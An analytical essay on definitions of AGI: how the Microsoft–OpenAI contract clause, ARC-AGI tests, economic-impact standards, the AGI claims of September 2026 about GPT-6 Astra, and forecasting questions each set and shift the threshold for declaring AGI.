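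A system could also be fully general and earn nothing because its developer gave it away. Competition could have nearly the same effect. If three companies released equally capable systems, each would have to cut its price to keep its customers. Most of the benefit would go to those customers, and profits could shrink to almost nothing even as the systems did more of the world's work. Growth-based definitions of transformative AI at least count output across the whole economy, whereas the $100 billion test counted only one company's profits.

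Reported profit also depends on accounting choices. A developer that spends all its income on training the next model reports no profit, however much customers pay for the current one. The published extracts from the 2023 agreement don't specify whether such spending counted as a cost.

The reported test required only the *ability* to generate the profits. This made it a test of potential effect, so OpenAI could in principle have declared AGI before earning the money. Such an ability would be hard to prove. Suppose a model has 200 million customers who each pay $200 a year and cost $150 a year to serve. It makes $10 billion a year, so OpenAI could argue that it is able to make $100 billion in ten years. The next month, a rival offers a similar model for $150 a year. OpenAI has to match the price, and its profit falls to zero, although the model's capabilities haven't changed.

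Long-term contracts at fixed prices would be better evidence than a simple projection, as would sales at several prices, which might show how many people would still buy if the price rose. But companies replace their models every few months, so any ten-year estimate has to count sales of later models as sales of today's model. Only $100 billion of actual profit would be conclusive. The word "ability" left room for the two companies to disagree about whether that was required. Microsoft had good reason to insist on it, since it would have kept its rights until then, while OpenAI had good reason to rely on a projection.

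### The expert panel

By 2025, Microsoft was worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft had leverage because OpenAI wanted to restructure and needed its approval. On October 28, 2025, OpenAI announced a new agreement under which it would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration.

Microsoft also became less dependent on the verdict on AGI. Its rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, and it could pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Its stake of about 27% in the restructured company was worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI got its restructuring and more freedom to work with others, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

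Several valuable rights still depended on AGI. The table compares them with the terms that replaced them six months later.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| License to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
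| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Developers' access to OpenAI's models through other clouds | Restricted until AGI | Allowed |

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the revenue share was about 20%. If OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, each year's delay in verifying AGI would have cost it about $10 billion. OpenAI still had a strong incentive to declare AGI, and Microsoft had an equally strong one to dispute it.

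A panel was a better judge than OpenAI's own board, but the companies published almost nothing about how it would work. They didn't name its members or explain who would choose them, how many would have to agree or what evidence they would see. Transformer pointed out that even the definition of AGI was unclear, and that is mostly what experts disagree about. Labor economists might count jobs or wages, while researchers who share Chollet's views would ask how efficiently the system learns and could reject one that did most office work. Applying the $100 billion test would have required accounting expertise. Whoever chose the members would therefore have had a lot of influence over the verdict.

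The published terms also gave the panel no power to act before OpenAI declared AGI. If OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it, nobody else could have started the process under those terms.

The companies were more exact elsewhere in the same agreement, where they set limits on computing power, which can be measured. The limits would apply to Microsoft's models if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before any declaration, and they were well above what developers were then using to train leading models. The companies didn't publish the numbers.

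The term AGI determined when the payments would stop, but neither chief executive showed much respect for it. Nadella had already dismissed self-declared AGI milestones, and The Decoder noted that in August 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called AGI "not a super useful term".

On February 27, 2026, when OpenAI announced new investors, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their partnership had not changed. They said the contract still had the same definition of AGI and the same process for judging whether it had been achieved. They didn't give the definition, so readers couldn't tell whether it was the wording from 2019, the profit test or something else.

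### Dates instead of AGI

Two months later the companies dropped the clause. Under the agreement it announced on April 27, 2026, OpenAI pays Microsoft the same share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded from that phrase that the AGI condition was gone. The payments have a total cap, which The Information reported as $38 billion, according to GeekWire.

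Microsoft lost its exclusive license, but it no longer shares its own revenue with OpenAI, and no declaration of AGI can now stop OpenAI's payments to it before 2030. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, and its total payments to Microsoft are capped. In exchange, it gave up the chance to end those payments early by building AGI. The payments did not change when OpenAI spoke of an "AGI era" in September 2026.

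The trial of Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission to make AGI benefit humanity, began in late April 2026, the same week the companies dropped the clause. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case", The Information reported, and treated it as a case about broken promises, although Musk's accusation might have led a court to decide what AGI means.

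### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon's investment in OpenAI may also have depended on AGI. *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* (Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes, February 2026) reported on negotiations between the two companies. Amazon would invest $15 billion immediately. The other $35 billion would depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching an AGI milestone, according to Reuters' summary of the report, *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026). This would have reversed the incentives in Microsoft's contract, since AGI would have triggered a payment instead of ending one. An investor in Amazon's position would want proof of AGI before paying, just as Microsoft wanted proof before losing its rights.

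The final terms don't confirm the report. Amazon announced that it would invest the $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". According to GeekWire's account of the official filings, which Climateer Investing (2026) reposted, either a public offering or a "Mandatory Funding Event" could force Amazon to pay, but the definition of the second was blacked out. Amazon could also buy the remaining shares at any time. GeekWire noted that The Verge and others had only speculated that the hidden milestone was AGI.

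Mentat, a little-known website, quotes Altman as denying it: "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." Even if the quotation is accurate, it doesn't rule out the reported condition, because that condition would have triggered a payment at AGI rather than ended the deal.

By August, Amazon had paid out its full $50 billion investment in OpenAI. Drecksler (2026) reported in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* that Amazon sent $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after the end of June, although OpenAI had not gone public. Amazon's filing doesn't identify the milestones that triggered the payments.

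Amazon's first payment does not show that OpenAI had secretly met a definition of AGI. A Mandatory Funding Event would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares within five business days. Unless those five days spanned June 30, Amazon probably made the first payment under another term or by choice. There is no public evidence that any of the $50 billion depended on AGI.

### Would a learning-efficiency test have worked better?

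The contract needs a definition that both companies can apply to the same evidence and get the same answer. It also needs a judge that neither company controls, because the decision will cost one of them money, and an end date in case AGI never arrives. The 2019 wording had neither such a definition nor an independent judge. The profit test relied on better evidence but left the decision to OpenAI. The panel replaced OpenAI as the judge, but outsiders don't know what standard it would apply.

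An efficiency test could have solved much of this. If the contract had ended Microsoft's exclusive rights when an OpenAI model scored 90% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, ARC Prize, which is independent of both companies, would have run the test and published the score. The lawyers would have needed to specify the harness and the scoring rules in advance. GPT-6 Astra would have passed with one harness and failed with the other, and ARC Prize changed the scoring rules three weeks after the launch. Both are ordinary drafting problems, and they look much easier than deciding what "most economically valuable work" means.

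Timing would have been a harder problem, because ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, a month before the companies dropped their clause. In 2019, the lawyers would have had to choose an older test or let someone replace it later, and a replacement would have brought back the question of who decides.

More importantly, the result would have had little to do with what either company wanted to protect. Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights because a model had become good at unfamiliar grid games, even though GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. A model that needed enormous amounts of training but then did most of the world's office work would never have triggered the clause, although the 2019 contract was meant to keep that kind of system out of Microsoft's license.

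The companies didn't need a definition of AGI for the commercial side of their partnership. Investors who want a certain return can ask for a sum of money and a date, and Microsoft has had both for its revenue share since April 2026. But a date doesn't serve OpenAI's original aim of keeping AGI out of the hands of a single company's shareholders. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft will have a license to it, as it does to any other OpenAI model. To serve that aim, a clause would have had to depend on a measure of what a system can do. For example, an outside body could test how much of the paid work done in 2019, weighted by wages, the system could take over.

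## Whether impact definitions keep a fixed standard

Defining advanced AI by its impact might stop people from changing the standard once a system meets it. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could reply that chess had never required real intelligence. A similar reply would be hard to find if the world economy began to double every two and a half years. Everyone would see the change in wages, prices and building sites, and no developer could have produced it by training a model on the answers to a test.

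This argument works best for enormous effects that have already happened. Annual growth of 30% would settle most disputes, but growth of 4% wouldn't, because economists could attribute it to AI, data center construction or an ordinary good year. The argument doesn't help with the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which concerns what AI could do. Until employers use a system widely, people have to judge it by tests, as they do under the other kinds of definition.

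### How a standard can move

Suppose a school requires students to "know French well" before they graduate. The school could change the definition by requiring German too. It could keep the definition but change the exam, perhaps because copies have leaked. Or it could keep the wording but start interpreting "well" as "well enough to order lunch".

The school needs a new exam once students have seen the old one. A new definition is fair if the school announces it and applies it only to future students. The new reading of "well" is the hardest change to detect because the wording of the requirement stays the same.

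Definitions based on realised effects have no test questions that could leak, but people can still rewrite them or read them differently. "Comparable to the industrial revolution" is about as open to interpretation as "well". Muehlhauser thought most readers imagined a much smaller change than Karnofsky meant, and Nadella gave growth figures ranging from 5% to 10% in a single answer.

### Three ARC-AGI tests in seven years

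Efficiency definitions depend on tests, and ARC Prize has replaced its main test twice. In ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept this format but required longer chains of reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games a year later.

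| Test | Early score | Later high score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20%, winner of the 2020 contest | 87.5%, OpenAI's o3, December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 3%, o3, May 2025 | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Below 1%, leading models | 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |

*ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's technical paper, reports the 2020 result and the first ARC-AGI-3 scores. The 3% figure comes from Chollet and colleagues' 2025 paper on ARC-AGI-2. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

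The foundation also runs contests for smaller programs, where scores rose steeply too. The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best entry had reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 with test-time training, in which a model briefly retrains itself during the test. The 2025 winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize put its cost at 20 cents a puzzle.

A year later, four teams passed 85%, the threshold for a grand prize that nobody had won before. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25% and that Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms Chen's score and the prize.

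Later ARC-AGI tests take people longer but have lasted less time. A person needs about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 less than two, and ARC-AGI-3 six months. Under a forum post by intenex, the commenter mvkel quoted Chollet as saying he had expected ARC-AGI-3 to last "about a year", depending on how much developers targeted it.

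### What ARC Prize changed

ARC Prize wrote in the technical paper that the gap between current AI and human-level AGI is "definitionally a moving target". That gap can shrink while the goal stays where it is, and ARC Prize's definition still rests on the learning efficiency that Chollet proposed in 2019. On this view, the foundation changed its tests but kept its standard, as the school did when its exam leaked. ARC Prize believes that training on similar puzzles inflated scores on its first two tests.

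Even under a fixed definition, tests can rule out AGI more easily than they can confirm it. By ARC Prize's standard, a single skill that people learn faster than AI shows that AI isn't AGI, but no number of passed tests can show that it is. The designers also look for tasks that people can learn and AI can't, so AI scores low on each new test at first because of how they chose the tasks. If they instead drew games at random from everything an ordinary person can learn in an hour, without first checking how well AI does on them, an AI that kept matching people on these samples would have a much better claim to meet the definition.

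The next test may make it harder to claim that the definition hasn't changed. ARC Prize is exploring how to evaluate "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI, and "open-ended innovation". In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger already use the name ARC-AGI-4 for a test of such innovation.

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize compared AI with about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for puzzle skill. Few of them could improve an AI system or make an important invention. If the next test compared AI with successful inventors, the standard would rise from ordinary to exceptional ability, which would change the definition even if ARC Prize presented it as a new test. ARC Prize could keep the standard fixed by testing inventions that most people can manage, such as making up a game that strangers enjoy or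 finding three uses for a broken umbrella.

### How valuable work drifts away from AI

The Charter's definition has a different problem, because its standard can move even if no one changes the definition, the test or the reading. A hypothetical country has 100 workers who all earn the same, with 60 in offices and 40 in hospitals, in kitchens and on building sites. In 2026 an AI outperforms people at all the office work, which is 60% of paid work, so it meets the standard of "most economically valuable work". Employers then replace office staff with the AI, and by 2036 only five people still work in offices, while the other 95 nurse, cook and build. If the AI hasn't changed, it now outperforms people at only 5% of the work they do for pay, so it no longer counts as AGI.

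The same thing happens if all 60 office workers lose their jobs and never find new ones. The other 40 people earn all the country's wages, for work that the AI can't do, so the AI's share falls to zero. By this definition the country would have no AGI, even though AI had put 60% of the workforce out of work.

Even an AI that keeps improving might never meet the standard. Suppose that in 2026 AI outperforms people at 40% of the work they do for pay. Over the next ten years, employers stop paying people for that work, and the workers spread out over the remaining kinds in the same proportions as before. The AI then learns 40% of what is left, and the cycle repeats. After $n$ rounds of learning, the share of the original work that AI can do is

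$$1-(1-0.4)^n$$

| Year | Share of that year's paid work AI can do | Share of 2026's paid work AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40% | 40% |
| 2036 | 40% | 64% |
| 2046 | 40% | 78% |
| 2056 | 40% | 87% |

In a hypothetical scenario, AI can do almost everything by 2056 that people did for a living in 2026, but anyone who applied the Charter's definition to each year's current jobs would have concluded every year that AGI had not yet arrived.

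Work arguably keeps its value when machines do it. OpenAI wrote "economically valuable" in the Charter, not "done for wages", so one could also count what customers spend on the AI's work. Whether the AI meets the standard then depends on how much more of that work customers buy when its price falls. Suppose customers in the first example used to spend $60 on office work and $40 on everything else, and AI cuts the price of office work by 95%. If they buy five times as much office work as before, they spend $15 on it, which is 27% of the new total of $55. If they buy thirty times as much, they spend $90, or 69% of the total. An AI with the same abilities would meet the standard only in the second case, because customers there want more office work.

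The standard set by a growth threshold changes in a similar way, because statisticians weight each product by its current share of spending. If software makes up 20% of spending, doubling its output adds about 20% to the economy. If AI then makes software so cheap that its share falls to 2%, another doubling adds about 2%. The more AI lowers the price of what it produces well, the harder it becomes to reach 30% growth by producing more of it. In a related effect, which economists call Baumol's cost disease after William Baumol, industries that are slow to become more productive take up a growing share of spending.

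### What happened to farm work

Farming's share of American workers fell from about 40% in 1900 to about 2% in 2000, although the country had far more people to feed. Workers moved to factories and then to shops, hospitals and offices.

Suppose someone had announced in 1900 that machines would have "arrived" once they could do most economically valuable work. A fully automatic farm perfected that year would have gone most of the way to meeting that standard, while the same farm perfected in 2000 would have covered about one job in fifty. By then, tractors, combine harvesters and fertilizer had already moved most of the workers off the land.

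The comparison is imperfect because farm machines made each farmer more productive instead of replacing farmers altogether, though AI could affect many jobs in the same way. Farming's share of all work still fell, so the drift can happen without full automation.

The mechanization of farming is less of a problem for definitions based on history as a whole. It is part of a huge rise in output per person on Muehlhauser's long-run charts, and it remains part of that rise even though few people farm today.

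### Fixing the comparison at a past date

The obvious remedy is to name the year whose work counts, as Karnofsky did with the jobs of 2016. In the example with four rounds of learning, an AI that had to do most of the work of 2026 would pass in 2036, with 64% of that work, and nothing employers or workers did afterwards could change that result. Forecasters who disagreed in 2026 would still be arguing about the same event ten years later.

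The first drawback of a fixed list of jobs is that it becomes less relevant. Someone choosing a career in 2056 would learn little from hearing that AI can do 87% of the work of 2026. Developers could also target the list, building one specialized system after another until they had covered it. Self-driving tractors, automatic looms and washing machines could cover much of the work of 1900 in the same way, but nobody would call that collection of machines AGI. Chollet's complaint about buying skill therefore applies to a list of old jobs as much as to any other known test, although a developer who worked through the whole list would still have changed the economy.

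Testing also gets harder as time passes. A bookkeeper in 2036 will probably spend the day supervising software, so it may be difficult to find anyone who still does the job as people did in 2026.

Researchers can preserve some of the evidence in advance. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index keep professionals' finished work and the instructions for it. In 2036 a grader could still compare a new model's work with what a professional delivered in 2025, provided that the tasks hadn't leaked into the model's training data. But these collections cover only some computer-based occupations. For physical work such as cleaning hotel rooms, a grader could judge a 2036 robot by the 2025 standard only if someone had recorded what guests expected in 2025.

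Statisticians face the same choice when they measure inflation. A basket of goods from 1990 contains camera film and no mobile data, so they update the basket and link the new figures to the old ones. People who track AI could likewise publish one figure for a fixed year's work and another for the current year's work. In the example, these figures would be 87% and 40% in 2056. Readers who saw only the first could think that people had almost nothing left to do, and readers who saw only the second could think that AI had made no progress in thirty years.

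### The claims of September 2026

Fixing a date doesn't help if people who announce AGI name no standard. At the briefing for GPT-6 Astra's launch on September 3, Greg Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we’re there", as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He thought it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left users to decide whether the model qualified.

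Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes an exchange from The New Stack, a technology news site, in which a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A spiritual concept has no threshold, so no evidence could show that Brockman was wrong.

Brockman had been a little more specific in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. The interviewer suggested that AGI has something to do with learning continuously. Brockman answered that what matters is whether a system can learn from you and adapt to your needs, and that it makes no difference whether it does so by changing its internal settings or by writing notes in a "scratchpad". This is much closer to a learning-efficiency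 definition than to the one in OpenAI's Charter.

By that standard Astra's results are mixed, because it scored far lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it had only its own notes to rely on.

Later in the interview Brockman predicted that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This is yet another standard, and applying it would require surveying people about what they count as AGI. He admitted that OpenAI had originally expected a single moment that everyone would recognize as AGI.

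Brockman hadn't named a criterion, so journalists supplied their own. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that OpenAI had declared the AGI era based on its 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, connected the same phrase with the model's ability to use a computer, which is a practical skill, not learning efficiency.

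Forlini also wrote that OpenAI once defined AGI as a system that can do "all economically valuable work as well as or better than humans". The Charter says "most" rather than "all", and it requires the system to "outperform" humans. Changing "most" to "all" makes the standard far stricter, while letting a system merely match humans makes it easier to meet. Forlini presumably intended neither change, but a reader who knew only this version would be arguing about a different definition.

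Jensen Huang's position is even less clear. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, in March 2026 he first declared that AGI had arrived, pointing to the popularity of the AI agent OpenClaw, and said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. On an earnings call in late August, he called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. That standard doesn't require generality, so a chess program would meet it.

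Eleven days later, on September 6, Jensen Huang again declared that AGI had arrived. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reported that he was responding to OpenAI's launch of Astra.

### Astra beside older tests

The AGI Society responded on September 10 by comparing Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. Some came from a survey from its 2020 conference, including Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test and the test of making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Newer proposals included the Levels of AGI and a list of ten very different tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to this list when he replied to Huang. He and Brundage had stated the tasks and the required number in advance, which makes their standard harder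 to change than "most people's AGI threshold".

The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a system has to create something its designers can't explain from its design. Nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed abilities. A careful evaluator would have to leave those rows blank, so the comparison supports neither Huang's announcement nor a confident denial of it.

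The AGI Society also had to decide which system it was judging. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then converted it into a computer-checkable form. The society warned against crediting Astra with what several systems had done. However, the Charter uses the plural "systems", which might allow people to count the two models together.

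### Verdicts on one model

The table applies the main definitions to GPT-6 Astra, using evidence up to early December 2026. "Open" means the evidence is inconclusive.

| Definition | Requirement | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, "Emerging" | Match an unskilled person, or do somewhat better, at most cognitive tasks | Weaker chatbots qualified in 2023 | Met |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" | Match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | No agreed set of tasks | Open |
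| Hendrycks and colleagues | Score 100% across ten abilities | GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing memories | Open |
| ARC Prize | Learn any human skill as efficiently as people | Human parity on one set of games, with the adapter | Open |
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperform people at most paid work | Passed 20.8% of Remote Labor Index projects | Not met |
| Mann's Economic Turing Test | Get hired by an employer who takes it for a person | Its successor fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee | Open |
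| Microsoft contract, 2023 version | Be able to generate about $100 billion in profit | The clause ended before the launch | Never applied |
| Karnofsky's work condition | Do most jobs of 2016, or those earning over half of wages, at similar cost | Failed most freelance projects and can't do physical work alone | Not met |
| Growth thresholds | Raise world growth to 10% a year or more | US growth at an annual rate of 4.3% | Not met |

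The growth row provides very little evidence about Astra itself, because OpenAI released the model with less than four weeks left in the third quarter and it could hardly have affected the figure. Someone who defines AGI by growth would have to give the same answer about any new model, however capable.

Whether Astra meets the Charter's definition depends on how one reads "most economically valuable work". Someone who wanted Astra to qualify could take the phrase to mean most of the short office tasks in GDPval. GPT-5.5 already matched or beat the experts on most of those, and Astra would very likely do at least as well. That reading leaves out nursing, building, long projects and the time people spend checking the results. It would change the verdict from "not met" to "met" without changing a word of the Charter, much as the school did with "well".

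An efficiency definition can be stretched in similar ways. A supporter could say that human parity on ARC-AGI-3 amounts to human parity in learning, and OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt's praise for "how efficiently it learns" in its launch announcement. But the foundation that wrote the definition rejected the stronger conclusion and also published the lower score. The Charter's definition has no such independent check, because OpenAI wrote it and also sells the models.

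### Who gains from an easier standard

Brockman and Huang both had reasons to prefer a standard that current products meet. Siegler thinks that AGI has become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one. TechSpot reported that when Huang praised Astra, he pointed out that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more would soon come online.

The end of the AGI clause may be part of why such claims became easier to make, since Microsoft no longer loses anything if OpenAI uses the term loosely. The other reason is surely that the models got better.

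A declaration still has drawbacks. Siegler argues that it makes people expect the world to change overnight and will not help with the growing backlash against AI. That could explain why Brockman added so many qualifications. Some people would also gain from a harder standard, including critics who have predicted failure and, to some extent, ARC Prize, whose work is finding tests that AI can't yet pass.

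OpenAI had already put less weight on the term before the launch. On April 26, 2026, the day before it announced the end of the AGI clause, it published a new statement of principles by its chief executive. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It is about twice as long as the Charter but mentions AGI twice, compared with the Charter's twelve times, and does not define it. One mention repeats OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the other refers to working with "other AGI efforts".

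Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI had become less concerned with AGI and was prioritizing a broader rollout of its technology. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) likewise described less attention to AGI and more to questions of power. Counting words is weak evidence about a company's priorities, and OpenAI's mission still depends on the term. But a company that uses a word in its mission without defining it can later apply it to almost any product.

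Leaving the term undefined doesn't count as a refinement under Aguilera Briones's rule, because it records no new standard. Altman promised in the same document to be open about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's operating principles change. If Brockman's learning criterion has replaced the Charter's economic one, OpenAI could keep that promise by publishing the new definition with a date and a threshold. People could then judge its next model by the new standard and Astra by the old one.

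## Which definition serves forecasting

Forecasts of AGI can be as hard to check as announcements of it. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes a yearly *State of AI Report*, in which he makes predictions for the next twelve months and grades those from the year before. The last of his nine predictions in October 2026 was "AGI 2027". *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that it is the only one of the nine without a definition. Benaich grades a prediction with several conditions on all of them, but this one has none, so it lacks a resolution criterion, the written rule that decides whether a forecast event has happened.

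Writing the rule down doesn't end the trouble, because small differences in wording can move the forecast date by decades.

### Every task or every occupation

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which 352 machine-learning researchers estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The research project AI Impacts repeated the question in 2022 and again in 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The dates below are the years in which the average reaches 50%.

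The surveys also included a question about when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the forecast dates for the two should be about the same. The diffusion lag can't explain the gap, because according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), both questions were about whether machines could do the work, even if nobody used them.

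80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, suggests that respondents may not have thought carefully. It also suggests that they may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as priest, even after AI could do everything better, but this seems less likely because AI Impacts had told them to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as juror. The occupation question also came after questions about particular jobs, and someone who has just thought about a surgeon's work may well give a later date.

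### One group, several definitions

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament for 169 people, 80 of them "superforecasters" with excellent records on shorter-range questions. FRI later surveyed many of them again. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the median answers.

The superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound change. They gave only a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by then, defined as world output rising more than 15% above its previous yearly record. The experts gave 25% and 16%. In the tournament itself, superforecasters had given about a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. They evidently expected him to apply a looser standard than the survey's.

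The follow-up survey also included a question about the chance of that same 15% rise in output by 2100, without calling it transformative AI. The superforecasters' median was 3%, lower than the 3.8% they had given for 2070, and the experts' fell from 16% to 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because a later deadline can't make the rise less likely. The name "transformative AI" presumably brought to mind vivid stories that a bare growth figure did not.

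### What current questions require

In early December 2026, the median on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was April 15, 2030 (Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*). In February it had been 2033. A copy of the rules in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* lists four conditions that a single system must meet:

- It passes for human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it.
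- It controls a robot that assembles a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions.
- It averages at least 90% on a large set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%.
- It solves 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

Metaculus' strong AGI question defines AGI by performance. 80,000 Hours considers the definition too strict, because robotics lags behind other abilities, and too lenient, because a system could pass without being able to manage a long project or make a discovery. In a very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the creator worried that a rigid model unable to gain new abilities might qualify.

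A version of this question in the 2022 tournament dealt with part of that worry by replacing the model car with an old Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, which the system had to learn in at most 100 hours of play. The 100-hour limit is a learning-efficiency requirement. 80,000 Hours treats the two versions as the same definition, but clumsy robot hands could delay the model-car version by years without affecting the Atari version.

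The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's AGI question, which requires an AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists.

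In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. People who quote the 2050 date tend to leave out that condition. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% implied by a median date gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These estimates are rough because medians from different questions don't strictly multiply.

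Settling the question by a vote also means that forecasters are partly predicting opinion. FRI corrected a related error in an earlier report, which had presented 23% as the probability of a "rapid" scenario by 2030. Experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the best match. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) spotted the mistake.

The same experts put the chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040 at 35%, well above the roughly 20% their other answers imply for AGI by 2039. They may agree with Karnofsky that AI can transform the world without being able to do every job, or they may find it easier to say yes to "as important as agriculture" than to a list of occupations.

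A growth threshold leaves less to opinion. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, official US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Comparing with the previous peak excludes a rebound from a recession. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

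The odds only roughly imply a 20% chance, because someone who expects money to matter less after explosive growth would want better odds than their true estimate warrants. The terms don't require proof that AI caused the growth, which makes the bet easy to settle but leaves a small chance that something other than AI decides it.

### When the lag hides agreement

Suppose two forecasters, Ines and Omar, both expect AI that can do most of 2025's office work to arrive in 2030. Ines thinks employers will need three years to hand the work over, while Omar thinks they will need twenty. If "AGI" means AI that can do the work, both forecast it for 2030. If it means AI that is doing the work, Ines forecasts 2033 and Omar 2050. That 17-year gap comes entirely from their different expectations about employers, though it looks like a disagreement about AI.

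A third forecaster, Ruth, expects the ability in 2045 and then five years of adoption, so she also says 2050. But Omar expects highly capable systems fifteen years before she does, which matters a great deal to anyone worried about misuse.

Ines and Omar should watch how quickly firms adopt the tools they already have, while Omar and Ruth should watch tests of ability, because different evidence bears on each disagreement. If a surprising new model convinced Omar that AI would become able to do the work in 2027, his forecast for when AI actually does the work would move only from 2050 to 2047, which readers could easily mistake for noise.

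A useful forecast therefore gives two dates, one for the ability and one for its use.

### From computing power to history

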